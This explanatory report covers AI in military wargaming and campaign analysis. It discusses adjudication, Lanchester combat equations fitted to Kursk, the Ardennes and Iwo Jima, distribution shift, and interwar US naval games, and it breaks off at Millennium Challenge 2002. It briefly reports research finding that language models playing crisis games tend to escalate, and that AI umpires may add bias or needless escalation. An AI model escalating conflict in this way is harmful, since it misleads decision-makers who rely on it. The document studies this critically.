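# AI in wargaming and campaign analysis when adversaries act in new ways

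## What are wargames and campaign analysis, and where does AI enter them?

A wargame is a structured contest in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Armed forces have run wargames for about two centuries to train officers and to think through wars that nobody has fought. In campaign analysis, analysts use mathematical models of combat to work out how a military operation might go. Both kinds of work now use AI systems to choose the enemy's moves, decide what moves achieve, draft scenarios and search the records afterwards. All these tools draw on past battles, earlier games or written text, but a real adversary can do something that none of those sources contain.

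A simulation is a model that someone runs forward in time to see how a situation develops. A combat model is the set of equations, or the software, that turns forces, conditions and orders into losses and movement. Neither needs a player, but a wargame does. RAND, an American research organisation, quotes Peter Perla's definition, which requires human players whose decisions affect events and are affected by them. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses the looser term "participants" for those whose decisions influence what happens next. That wording allows for AI players, which much recent research has used.

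In a wargame about an invented crisis, Blue, by convention one's own side, wants to keep a strait open to merchant shipping, and Red, the adversary, wants to close it for a month. On the first turn, Blue's players order four escorts to take a convoy through the northern channel, and Red's players order thirty missiles fired at it from the shore. Each of these orders is a move. Deciding what happens as a result is called adjudication. The adjudicator, often called the umpire, looks up the escorts' defences in a table, rolls a die and tells both teams that three missiles got through, one escort is on fire and two merchant ships have turned back. The teams plan their second turn from there. If Red then fires nothing and falsely announces that it has mined the channel, the umpire must judge whether the shipowners would believe it, because the table doesn't cover bluffs.

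Umpires have long disagreed about how much to rely on tables. Kriegsspiel, the Prussian game of the 1820s, settled moves with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires were using their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow, according to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026). The US Naval War College's handbook describes three methods. Rigid adjudication uses fixed rules and data to determine the result, while free adjudication relies on the umpire's professional judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication starts with the rules but lets the lead umpire change or overrule the result. Rigid rules can handle Red's missiles, but the imaginary minefield requires judgement. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, even calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality everyone else sees.

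### What the games are for

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) divides wargames into those that teach and those that answer a question. *Designing A Strange Game* (Worman, Frelinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a teaching game, *A Strange Game*, that gives players a new way to learn the basic theory of how states might use nuclear weapons. Teaching games tend to be rigid, with a strict order of events that fits a complicated fight into an afternoon or a few days. As a result, according to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, the scenario can drift away from reality and the rules can distract students from the lesson.

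Games that are meant to answer a question come in two forms. One is the exploratory game, which people use to study a problem that is new or that nobody can observe. Crisis 2030, a two-day game described on the MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* page, split 30 people from government, industry and universities into four teams representing the US government, European governments, the Russian government, and American and European companies. It was designed to explore how governments and firms would affect one another in a severe crisis. An older example is Proud Prophet, an American game of 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the shock helped move US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

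The other form is a game that designers plan to run many times so that they can compare the plays and draw inferences from them. One play of the strait game follows only one path through the crisis, so designers cannot tell from it how often Red would bluff, or whether Blue lost because of its plan or because of who was on its team. Panda and Reddie therefore place much of the value of a game played only once or twice in the players' reasons for their choices, which come out in the discussion afterward, rather than in who won.

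### Campaign analysis

Campaign analysis examines a whole operation rather than a single fight. *Campaign Analysis*, from the Military Operations Research Society (MORS), describes campaigns as lasting days to months, spanning at least a country or several of its provinces, and involving many different kinds of forces. The analysis of a single mission, by comparison, seldom covers more than three days. *The Case for Campaign Analysis* (Tecott and Halterman, 2021) defines the method as using a model and techniques for managing uncertainty to answer questions about military operations. Scholars had used it for years without formally setting it out. Tecott and Halterman divide it into six steps, which the strait can illustrate.

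1. Question selection. Can Blue keep merchant ships moving through the strait for a month?
2. Scenario development. The analyst fixes who is fighting, where the forces start, what each side wants and how much warning Blue has.
3. Model construction. In the simplest possible model, the number of ships hit equals the number of missiles Red fires multiplied by the share that get through.
4. Value assignment. Say that Red has 600 missiles, that 10 per cent get through, and that shipowners stop sailing after 80 hits. The model gives 60 hits, and the strait stays open.
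5. Sensitivity analysis. The analyst changes the values to see which of them matter. If 15 per cent get through, Red scores 90 hits and the strait closes. The answer flips at 80 divided by 600, or a little over 13 per cent.
6. Presentation of results. An honest summary would not be "the strait stays open". It would be that the answer hangs on whether Blue's defences stop about 87 missiles in every hundred, and that nobody knows this figure so exactly.

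The method handles uncertainty about numbers in its fifth step. This step helps less with uncertainty about what Red will do. The false minefield is not a value in the model, so changing the 10 per cent will not produce it, but a game with human players might. For this reason, some analysts alternate between games and models. In *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, Davis (2022) describes a cycle in which a model helps to frame the game, the players do things the analysts had left out, and the analysts then revise the model. Davis presents this as one of several ways to connect games to other analysis.

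### The jobs AI can take

AI can be the subject of a wargame without taking any part in it. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules of a commercial tabletop game to see how future AI-enabled autonomous combat vehicles would fare against remotely operated ones. This section covers AI that helps to run or play the game, which it can do in four roles.

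The most obvious role for AI is as a player, usually Red. This is not a new idea. Davis (1988), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, described a large program that combined rule-based modelling with conventional simulation, and noted that the field had no acknowledged experts and no experimental data. Today the case for machine players rests largely on how many games they can play. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, lists what distorts games with human players: their backgrounds bring biases that are hard to measure, their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and games push people towards action. Separating these effects would take more plays than even a rich sponsor could pay for, whereas software can play without rest.

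Panda and Reddie reject the substitution. They argue that a wargame is a way of studying human judgement under pressure, so a game between language models yields data about language models. How much this objection matters depends on the game's purpose. Ten thousand games between machines may add nothing if the sponsor wants to know how a Russian general staff might reason. It matters much less whether a person or a program plays the opponent when the aim is to check Blue's plan for a hole that any competent opponent could find. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, favour a middle course, in which AI helps the people in a game, and the simulated agents in a model, to understand how an adversary with its own uncertainties and mistaken impressions might see things.

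AI can be used as an adjudicator to speed up rulings. War Room reports that a few seminars at the Army War College tried this with language models in academic year 2026, in a simple tabletop exercise. Epstein tested how consistent such rulings are, using 378 player actions from nine scripted games. In these games, each player stated its odds of success, the adjudicator turned the odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. He kept every die roll fixed, so only a change in the ruling could change the outcome. When the same AI judge ruled on the same actions a second time, 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes changed if it started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, and 14 to 16 per cent changed if it set the number on its own. A panel of four AI judges produced a different outcome from the rulebook's on 40 of the 378 actions, but the total number of successes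 changed by only 8 because most of the differences cancelled out.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein belongs to the organisation whose exercise he tested. Some of the gap was also predictable, since a judge's rulings vary less when it starts from a given number. His figures measure consistency and cannot show which rulings were right. Still, the fact that changed rulings cancelled out matters for anyone who uses a game to study an adversary. The players in his test followed a script whatever the judge decided, but in a live game each changed ruling would give the teams a different situation to respond to, and a steady overall success rate would hide this.

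The remaining roles are less contentious. Language models can write scenarios, draft the news and intelligence reports that players receive between turns, and prepare answers to likely player questions. Panda and Reddie call this the most immediate high-value use, since designers now do it by hand and at some expense. Models can also search a game's record, which may run to hundreds of pages of notes, for moments when a team's decisions did not match its stated reasons. *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025), a talk at the training-technology conference ITEC, proposed the same for whole archives of past games. Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*, cite a British study that ranked the options in much this way, from speech transcription at the safe end to plan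 generation and adjudication at the high-risk, high-reward end.

### How much freedom the games allow

The difficulty of each job depends on how freely the players may act and how freely the adjudicator may rule. Matlin and colleagues sorted 100 studies of AI in wargames, published from 2020 to 2025, by these two factors. The table gives the counts from the first version of their review.

| What players may do | How the adjudicator rules | Examples | Studies |
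|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from fixed moves | By fixed rules | Chess, Go, StarCraft, the original Kriegsspiel | 52 |
| Choose from fixed moves | By judgement | Early Free Kriegsspiel, exercises with set military procedures | 6 |
| Speak and propose freely | By fixed rules | Diplomacy with negotiation, The Resistance: Avalon | 34 |
| Speak and propose freely | By judgement | Seminar games, matrix games (in which players argue for the effects of their moves), Model United Nations | 8 |

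Fixed rules decided what happened in 86 of the 100 studies. This helps researchers, because a computer can play thousands of such games and the score is never in dispute. Fixed rules also limit what an opponent can invent. Diplomacy players can make promises and lie, but the rules resolve only their written orders, which must be of a few permitted kinds. The bluff about the minefield belongs in the bottom row of the table, where Matlin and colleagues found 8 studies. They see particular risks there, since an AI umpire with wide discretion can introduce bias or needless escalation, and the risk grows when AI is also a player.

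The counts are only a rough guide. The review uses "wargame" broadly enough to include Pokémon battles, debt-collection talks and haggling at an online flea market, and it lists at least two papers twice. Only some of the hundred studies address actual military problems.

### Three ways the past gets in

Whatever its role, a system can get its picture of Red from coefficients, the fixed numbers in a combat model. Analysts choose them so that the model reproduces the results of recorded battles or trials. The 10 per cent in the strait example might come from earlier missile attacks on ships with similar defences. If so, it also reflects the other conditions of those attacks, including how the attackers timed their salvos and what the defenders expected.

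A program can also learn by playing inside a simulator. In self-play, it plays against copies of itself, at first more or less at random. After each game, a learning procedure makes the choices that led to a win slightly more likely and those that led to a loss slightly less likely. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and after a very large number of games the result is a policy, which is a rule that picks a move for any position. Such a program may never see a record of human play, but it still depends on past experience, because people wrote the simulator's list of possible moves and the effect of each from what they knew of existing weapons and earlier fights. If false announcements are not on the list, Red will never make one, however many games are played. Matlin and colleagues add that methods of this kind can be powerful solvers but do less well when the scenario is new.

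The third route is to learn from text. A language model learns from a large body of writing to predict how a passage continues, and is then trained further to give answers that people rate highly. Given a description of the strait and told to play Red's commander, it writes orders. It has no list of permitted moves, so it could propose the false minefield or something stranger. But its predictions of what a commander would do are based on what people have written, and Panda and Reddie argue that the writing on nuclear strategy is lopsided. The classic authors focus on threats and resolve, much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat, and governments publicly overstate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation of why language models escalate in simulated crises, but concede that nobody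 can say with confidence how much each of these influences affects a model.

One system can draw on the past in several of these ways at once. For example, a language model may write Red's orders while a fitted combat model calculates the losses. Red's intentions then come from books the language model was trained on, and its missiles' hit rate comes from old battles, and either may be out of date.

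## Why can a model fitted to past wars fail when the adversary changes its behaviour?

Fitted coefficients are easiest to examine in a model short enough to write on two lines. The best-known such model is the square law, which the British engineer F. W. Lanchester proposed in 1914 to show the advantage of concentrating forces. The law remains relevant because many larger simulations still calculate losses with equations of the same family (Dinges, 2001, *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*).

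### Lanchester's square law

Let B be the number of Blue units still fighting and R the number of Red units. Each Blue unit destroys b Red units an hour, and each Red unit destroys r Blue units an hour. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Lanchester had modern combat in mind, where many shooters can aim at one target. A side's losses therefore depend on how many enemies are firing at it, and its own numbers make no difference to them. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows how to find the winner without working through the battle hour by hour. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same from start to finish:

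bB² − rR² = constant

Blue wins if the constant is positive, because Red reaches zero first, and Red wins if it is negative. Each side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, so doubling a force increases its strength as much as making every unit four times as effective.

Suppose Blue has 1,000 units, Red has 1,200, b is 0.02 and r is 0.01. Blue's fighting strength is 0.02 × 1,000², or 20,000, and Red's is 0.01 × 1,200², or 14,400. The difference of 5,600 stays constant throughout the fight, so when Red has no units left, Blue wins with √(5,600 ÷ 0.02), or about 529 units. The fight lasts about 88 hours.

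### What the fits to real battles found

To fit the square law, an analyst needs both sides' strengths and losses for each day of a battle. The analyst plots Blue's daily losses against Red's strength and draws the straight line from the origin that passes closest to the points. The slope of that line is r, and the same procedure with the sides swapped gives b.

Many of the published fits use a more general form, from Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*:

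dB/dt = −r × R^p × B^q

with a matching equation for Red. The exponent p sets how strongly the enemy's numbers affect a side's losses, and q does the same for its own numbers. Setting p = 1 and q = 0 gives the square law. Setting both to 1 gives the linear law, which suits fire into an area where the shooter cannot see individual targets, because more targets in the area mean more hits. With p = 0 and q = 1, losses depend only on a side's own numbers. Lanchester never proposed this logarithmic or "log" law, and Dinges suggests that it could describe losses from disease or desertion.

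Analysts often measure a model's fit with R², which compares the model's errors with the errors from guessing the average daily loss every day. A perfect fit scores 1, a model no better than that guess scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

Bracken studied the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. He combined each side's forces into a single strength figure, counting a soldier as 1, an armoured carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40. Using 10 of the 33 days on record, he concluded that the linear law fitted best. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explained the disagreement by showing that a wide range of exponents fits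 about equally well, so a small change in method can greatly change which exponents fit best. None of the three laws fitted either battle well. According to Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, Lucas and Turkes obtained an R² of around 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk.

A more flexible model can fit the data better without being more believable. When Dinges let the exponents and the weapon weights vary together on ten days of the Ardennes campaign, R² rose to 0.69. But in the fitted model, an armoured carrier was equivalent to 197 soldiers, and doubling a force cut its own losses to about a sixteenth. He had fitted seven parameters to twenty observations, two for each day.

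Dinges mainly studied the Battle of Kursk, in which the German army attacked a bulge in the Soviet front in July 1943. He suspected that earlier fits were poor because they counted troops who were not fighting. The table gives the R² he obtained over 14 days with Bracken's weights.

| Units counted | Linear law | Square law | Log law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combat units | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Units in contact with the enemy | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
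| Units actually fighting | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

Counting only the fighting units greatly improved the fit. The linear law gave the best fit, 0.62, with a tank given no more weight than a soldier, which is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of Kursk as a tank battle.

Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, then divided the battle into four phases, in which the Germans attacked prepared defences, attacked hasty defences, defended against a counterattack and withdrew. Pincombe and colleagues report that R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. Using the average loss in each phase, without any law, also gave an R² of about 0.8. What the armies were doing mattered much more to the fit than the choice of equation. Chen and Chu (2001), in *Applying Lanchester's linear law to model the Ardennes campaign*, likewise improved the fit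 by adding a variable for the moment when a side switches between defence and attack. But these analysts could identify the switch because the battle was over, while a planner would have to know in advance when Red would switch.

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests against historical data and concludes that none established the square law. The institute, which studies the history of combat, built the data for all nine, so any errors in its records could affect several tests at once. The paper also dismisses the equations too broadly. Dinges, whose study is one of the nine, thought the linear law fitted the fighting units at Kursk quite well.

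Lanchester's square law had an older success with the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, obtained an R² of 0.994 for the battle. This is not comparable with the scores for Kursk, because he fitted the law to the number of American troops still in action, which changes slowly from day to day, rather than to each day's losses. The daily record also covers only the Americans, so the daily Japanese numbers came from the model itself. When Stymfal calculated the coefficient separately for each day, it varied widely and drifted downwards.

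The linear and log laws also fitted Iwo Jima well, at 0.90 and 0.94. But laws that fit one battle well can give different predictions for the next, and the fit doesn't settle which to expect. Under the square law, landing twice as many Americans would at first double Japanese losses and leave American losses unchanged. Under the log law, it would double American losses and leave Japanese losses unchanged.

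### Three kinds of novelty

In the invented battle, Blue won with 529 units left. Suppose the value b = 0.02 came from earlier battles in which Red fought in close formation. This time Red spreads out, Blue's gunners take twice as long to find each target, and b falls to 0.01. Blue's fighting strength drops to 10,000 against Red's 14,400, and Red wins with about 663 units left. Red wins whenever b is below 0.0144, the value at which b × 1,000² equals 14,400.

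Dispersal of this sort is a known action at an unfamiliar strength. The model has a parameter for it, but the value lies outside the range on record. Analysts can detect the danger through sensitivity analysis even if nobody foresees what Red will do, because the winner changes as they raise b from 0.005 to 0.03. Systematic methods extend this search to many assumptions at once.

Dispersal can also change the form of the equation. MacKay notes that tanks firing from scattered, hidden positions may force the enemy to fire at an area instead of at targets. Blue's fire then becomes less productive as Red's numbers fall. Suppose each Blue unit still destroys 0.02 Red units an hour at the outset, as in the record, but this rate falls in proportion to the number of Red units left. Red, which can still aim, wins with about 367 units. Because the initial rate matches the record, a Blue commander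 who checked the coefficient during the first hour would find nothing wrong.

Red might instead keep its usual formation and fight Blue's force one half at a time, perhaps by blocking a bridge when half of Blue's units have crossed. Each half has a fighting strength of 0.02 × 500², or 5,000. Red has about 970 units left after destroying the first half and about 663 after destroying the second. MacKay derives the general rule that fighting an enemy in N equal parts, one after another, divides the enemy's fighting strength by N.

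This is **a known action used in an unfamiliar way or combination**. Every coefficient keeps its recorded value and the equations handle each fight correctly, but somebody has to think of running them twice. Varying b is misleading here, because halving it to 0.01 produces the same 663 survivors as splitting the force. Both changes halve Blue's fighting strength. An analyst who saw only the result of varying b might recommend better gunnery, when Blue's problem was the bridge.

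Suppose Red raids the lorries that carry Blue's fuel. Blue's tanks run out of fuel 40 hours into the original battle, when Blue has about 658 units and Red about 554. The equations contain no fuel, lorries or roads, so the raid is **an action the model cannot represent**, and the calculation still ends in a Blue victory at hour 88.

No value of b or r represents the raid, because neither coefficient specifies how many lorries Red must destroy, how many units Red must take out of the main battle to do it, or whether guards on the road would stop it. An analyst could lower b because stranded tanks fight badly, and some value of b will reproduce almost any final score. But an analyst who does this has already thought of the raid and guessed its effect. As with the false minefield in the strait, the analyst could not have got the idea by varying the numbers.

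It would be easy to add a fuel term to the model, but fitting it would require records of battles in which one side attacked the other's fuel. The Kursk database covers ammunition and aircraft sorties, but Dinges notes that it leaves out logistics and support personnel, and fuel is not among the headings he lists. He thought 14 days of data were too few even to fit separate coefficients for each weapon type.

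### Why more of the same data does not help

A model fitted to past battles captures what happened under the strategies Red used in them, and each fitted coefficient is an average over those strategies. Suppose Red massed its forces in four-fifths of the recorded battles, where b was 0.022, and dispersed them in the rest, where b was 0.012. If the battles were of similar size, the fitted value is 0.02. If Red disperses in every future battle, the correct value is 0.012, and Red wins the invented battle with about 490 units left.

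In this case the mix of battles has changed, though Red has done nothing new. That is enough to cause distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people apply it to. More battles with the old mix would only make the 0.02 estimate more precise. If the record shows which battles were dispersed, the analyst can correct for a new mix by using the figure for those battles alone, but can't make the same correction for a strategy Red has never used.

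The same thing can happen within one battle, with the same armies and weapons, when the two sides change what they are doing. Dinges gives daily counts of soldiers and casualties in the fighting units at Kursk, which allow a rough check. From 5 to 11 July, while the Soviet army was mainly defending, it lost about 35 soldiers a day for every thousand Germans fighting. Applied to 12 July, when the Soviets counterattacked, that rate gives about 9,300 Soviet casualties, but the actual number was 18,072. The rate does reasonably well for the next two days, overshooting by 14 and 20 per cent. For 15 to 18 July, as the battle wound down, it gives about 24,700 casualties in total, compared with an actual figure of 7,447.

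Booth (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, raises a similar worry in *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming* about larger systems that learn from existing material. An AI cast as Red may play an "average" Red and so be more predictable than a real opponent. Booth advises against using AI to play Red. Finding out whether language models behave this way requires experiments on the models themselves rather than a curve fitted to casualties.

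### The adversary reads the plan

An adversary chooses its strategy partly in reply to Blue's plans, so a change in Blue's behaviour can make the old data on Red obsolete. At Kursk, for example, the Germans planned what Dinges describes as a classic pincer movement, of a kind that had encircled whole Soviet armies earlier in the war. But the Germans delayed, and Soviet intelligence learned the plan, down to the day of the attack. The Soviets used the time to prepare up to seven lines of defence, with anti-tank ditches and deep minefields. German planners could have been misled even by excellent records of the earlier encirclements, because the earlier defenders had not had the same chance to prepare.

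Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas (not the Lucas of the Kursk studies), who argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour. For example, in the decades after the Second World War, unemployment in several countries tended to be low when inflation was high. But that pattern came from years in which people expected fairly stable prices. If a government accepts more inflation to create jobs, firms and workers come to expect it and build it into prices and wages, and the extra jobs disappear. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists therefore need a model of how people make decisions.

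In the invented battle, Blue's plan corresponds to the policy and b to the estimated relationship. If Blue builds its army around long-range gunnery because Red has always massed, Red has a reason to stop massing. The value of 0.02 accurately described the past, but it may be useless for judging the plan that was based on it.

The military problem is harder than the economic one because Red gains by finding whatever case Blue's planners have handled worst, whereas workers who ask for higher wages are not trying to spoil the government's forecast. But Red can respond only to what it learns of Blue's plans, and its alternatives have drawbacks. A dispersed force, for example, needs to be able to regroup quickly if the enemy finds a way to aim at it again. Some departures from past behaviour are therefore much more likely than others, and the fitted model may remain fairly accurate against an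 adversary that is poorly informed or has few options.

Commanders' choices also shape the data analysts learn from. Pincombe and colleagues point out that commanders size their forces to the threat they expect, so expected losses help determine troop numbers, while the analyst wants to learn how troop numbers determine losses. At Kursk the two sides' strengths rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.6, which makes it hard to separate their effects. An earlier analyst had suggested that this explains why a side's losses appear to follow its own numbers. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the ratio of Soviet to German losses also moved in the direction the log law requires, which is the opposite of what the square law requires.

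Pincombe and colleagues found that, from the fourth day of the battle of Kursk onwards, the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. When they multiplied that tonnage by the number of Soviet soldiers, the result had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. Lanchester's equations use the number of soldiers as a stand-in for the amount of shooting, which was a poor approximation at Kursk.

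### Which battles get into the record

The historical record is small as well as out of date. Bracken remarks that day-by-day histories covering both sides of a battle are very rare, which is why analysts have returned to the Ardennes and Kursk so often. The two campaigns involved many of the same weapons, were fought within about eighteen months of each other, and had the German army on one side. Neither provides evidence about a blockade, an insurgency or a war with drones.

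The recorded battles are also not a random sample. MacKay suspects that few people could keep accurate daily figures during the kind of fighting Lanchester described, a constant slaughter without much tactical direction. The good figures that exist probably describe smaller and more varied engagements. If he is right, the square law could be sound for the battles it was meant for and still fail most of the available tests. This is a fair defence of the law, but it doesn't help a planner, who would be relying on the law where nobody has been able to check it.

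Funding and interest also affect which battles are included in a database. The Dupuy Institute says it built its databases gradually through a series of contracts. A study of urban warfare led it to add the battles for the Channel ports, Aachen and Kharkov, and it also entered 192 engagements from Kursk alone. Many of the Kursk engagements share the same commanders, weather and plans, so they provide far fewer than 192 independent pieces of evidence. A model fitted to such a collection can look well supported even though it mostly reflects the fighting in one place during one summer.

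Some of the most important cases are missing from a database of battles because no battle took place. A commander who expects to lose will try to avoid fighting, and one who has run out of supplies may surrender before a battle starts. If raids on fuel worked so well that they prevented the main battle, the database would contain little trace of them. It would contain many battles in which both armies had fuel, and a model fitted to those would make fuel look unimportant.

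Booth calls the general difficulty a gap between complexity and scarcity. Simple strategic models suit problems with few actors and clear thresholds, and statistical methods suit problems with many past examples. Decision-makers often ask about conflicts that are too complicated for simple models and have too little history for statistical methods. An AI system's output is especially hard to check in these cases because there is no outcome to compare it with.

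### What carries over from one war to the next

Much of warfare does not depend on the adversary's plans. A tank needs fuel whoever the enemy is, a bridge can carry only so much traffic, and a ship takes about as long to cross a given stretch of sea as it did last year. These facts of physics, geography and logistics are the strongest reason to think that models built on past experience can still be useful in a new kind of war. They are also similar to what Lucas advised economists to look for, the underlying things that stay the same when policy changes.

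Red still faces physical limits when it changes its behaviour. If it has 600 missiles, it cannot fire 700. At Kursk, the German advance in the south had to cross the river Psel, the last natural barrier before the town, whatever tactics the Germans chose. An analyst can use these limits to rule out some of Red's options without a theory of how Red thinks.

They can even help with the fuel raid. Suppose Blue's 1,000 units are tanks that each burn 500 litres a day, and each lorry brings 10,000 litres on its one daily trip. Blue needs 50 lorries. If Red destroys 20 of them, the other 30 can supply only 600 tanks once the reserves run out. This calculation requires no record of earlier raids, so it would hold even against an enemy Blue had never fought.

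But it starts from someone's suggestion that Red might attack the lorries, and it doesn't show whether the raiders would get through, which depends on how Blue guards the road and how Red responds to the guards. Many coefficients in combat models look like physical constants but depend on what the two sides choose to do. A gun's range depends mostly on its engineering, but the share of its shots that hit depends on where the enemy chooses to be, and the losses a unit inflicts in a day depend on whether its commander attacks, waits or withdraws.

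MacKay observes that modern simulations are far more detailed than Lanchester's equations and should predict much better if their many assumptions are correct. A detailed simulation can include fuel, roads and separate types of weapon, and engineering tests can supply some of its numbers without any battle data, so it is more dependable on questions such as how far a force can move in a day. But it still needs a way to choose Red's moves. If it uses a rule fitted to past campaigns, it may calculate the fuel consumption of every lorry correctly but never have Red raid the lorries.

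## Did earlier wargames and military forecasts miss what adversaries then did?

A person playing Red might think of raiding the lorries, which is one of the main reasons to include people in a game. But people have blind spots too. A game or forecast can go wrong because the people who produced it lacked facts, because nobody imagined what the adversary would do, or because somebody did imagine it and others disregarded the result. The American naval games before the Pacific war, a very large exercise in 2002 and the forecasts of a short war in Ukraine together include examples of all three.

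### The Naval War College and the kamikazes

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played out a war with Japan in wargames year after year. Each course ended with a month-long "Big Game" that usually simulated all or part of the navy's war plan, according to the naval historian Norman Friedman, writing for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Students played both sides, and each side was free to wreck the other's plan.

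Admiral Chester Nimitz, a member of the Naval War College's class of 1923, commanded the US Pacific Fleet for most of the war with Japan. In *An Address to Naval War College*, a talk the archive dates to 10 October 1960, fifteen years after the war ended, he said that so many people had re-enacted the war at the college, in so many ways, that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics towards the end of the war".

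Sources word Nimitz's remark differently. *Planning for the Kamikazes* (Hanley, 2017) has him refer to the game rooms "here", while a Hoover Institution essay has "there" and keeps a stumble in the middle of the sentence. In the Hoover Institution webinar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Jon Scott Logel, a professor in the college's wargaming department, said that the college arrived at the familiar version by corresponding with Nimitz after he retired, and that it became myth in 1962. Nimitz was also a witness loyal to the college. In a letter to its president, *Chester W. Nimitz letter to Charles L. Melson* (1965), he credited the college with whatever success he had achieved in strategy and tactics.

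Hanley calls the remark an overstatement, though he agrees that repeated games helped Nimitz understand events as they happened and adjust his strategy. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that the games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the fleet that won the war. In another essay for the Hoover Institution, Logel argues that the games succeeded as experience rather than as prediction, and that advocates of wargaming have described them in whatever way suited their case.

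The games did show that one American war plan could end in disaster. Until 1933, the plan was to send the fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. In that year's Big Game, as Friedman described it in the webinar, the Americans beat the Japanese fleet as usual, but Manila fell before they could reach it, and most of their battleships were damaged below the waterline. The Japanese could go home for repairs, but the Americans had no dry dock within reach, so their damaged ships would have sunk at anchor. The college's evaluator sent this conclusion to the head of the navy, who replaced the plan with a step-by-step advance across the Pacific, which is how the navy later fought the war.

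Friedman lists more things that the games missed than Nimitz did. American intelligence on Japanese ships was poor, and the navy did not know what Japan's torpedoes could do. Night torpedo attacks were routine in the games, so the players had imagined the right action but had the wrong numbers for it. Powers, in the *International Journal of Naval History*, uses the night fighting at Guadalcanal as an example of a surface fleet that met a kind of battle it did not expect and failed to adapt. The games' rules also left out lucky hits, so no ship could blow up as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941. The players treated the war as a duel between two navies and gave little thought to whether Japan might try to drive the European powers out of Asia at the same time.

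By breaking Japanese codes and watching a Japanese exercise, the American navy learned that Japan knew its war plan and had a good answer to it. According to Friedman, this did not change the plan. The navy changed it only after the 1933 game showed the Americans losing their fleet.

The failure to foresee kamikaze attacks came more from a lack of imagination than a lack of data. Interwar wargames had included many aircraft, but from October 1944 Japanese pilots used them in an unfamiliar way, deliberately crashing them into Allied ships. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1946) describes the campaign as coolly calculated and nearly successful. In the last seven months of the war, American naval forces in the Pacific suffered almost twice as many casualties as in any comparable earlier period, and the article attributes most of the losses to these attacks.

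The games listed "fanatical bravery" among Japan's characteristics. But Americans played the Japanese side, and Friedman says they played it as Americans. He found no game that made real use of Japanese attitudes, although the college held lectures on Japanese thinking. The students would also have had to imagine Japan near the end of a losing war, with most of its experienced naval pilots dead.

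### How many games does it take to leave no surprises?

A blog review, Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame history* (2019), quotes another version of Nimitz's claim from Friedman's book. In this version, everything that happened in the Pacific except the kamikazes had been experienced by someone at the college at some time. This wording makes it clearer that the claim is little evidence of prediction.

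Suppose that each play of a game has a 2 per cent chance of including some event that later happens. If a college runs 150 plays, and they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them includes the event is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The college could then truthfully say that the event was no surprise, although on average only three of the 150 plays included it and nobody knew beforehand which three to believe. Many of the other plays will describe wars that never happened. In one Newport game, the Soviet Union was going to join the war once the American fleet arrived, so the fleet took a northern route past the Aleutian Islands, and the Japanese commander spent weeks searching for it.

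Such wide coverage is still useful because an officer who has met a problem once in a game, even a game that got everything else wrong, may recognise it sooner when it is real. Hanley and Logel credit the games with roughly this benefit.

More games would not necessarily have produced a kamikaze attack, because an action that the rules or the players' habits exclude cannot appear in any game. Newport's games, like the recorded engagements at Kursk, were also far from independent, because the students came from one navy and used much the same rules and war plan.

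### Millennium Challenge 2002

Friedman relays a naval officer's observation that exercises with real ships cost so much that everyone has to get a chance to take part, so the designers cannot let one side fail to find the other, even though this happens in war. Millennium Challenge 2002 combined a wargame with an exercise of this kind, and the two purposes conflicted.

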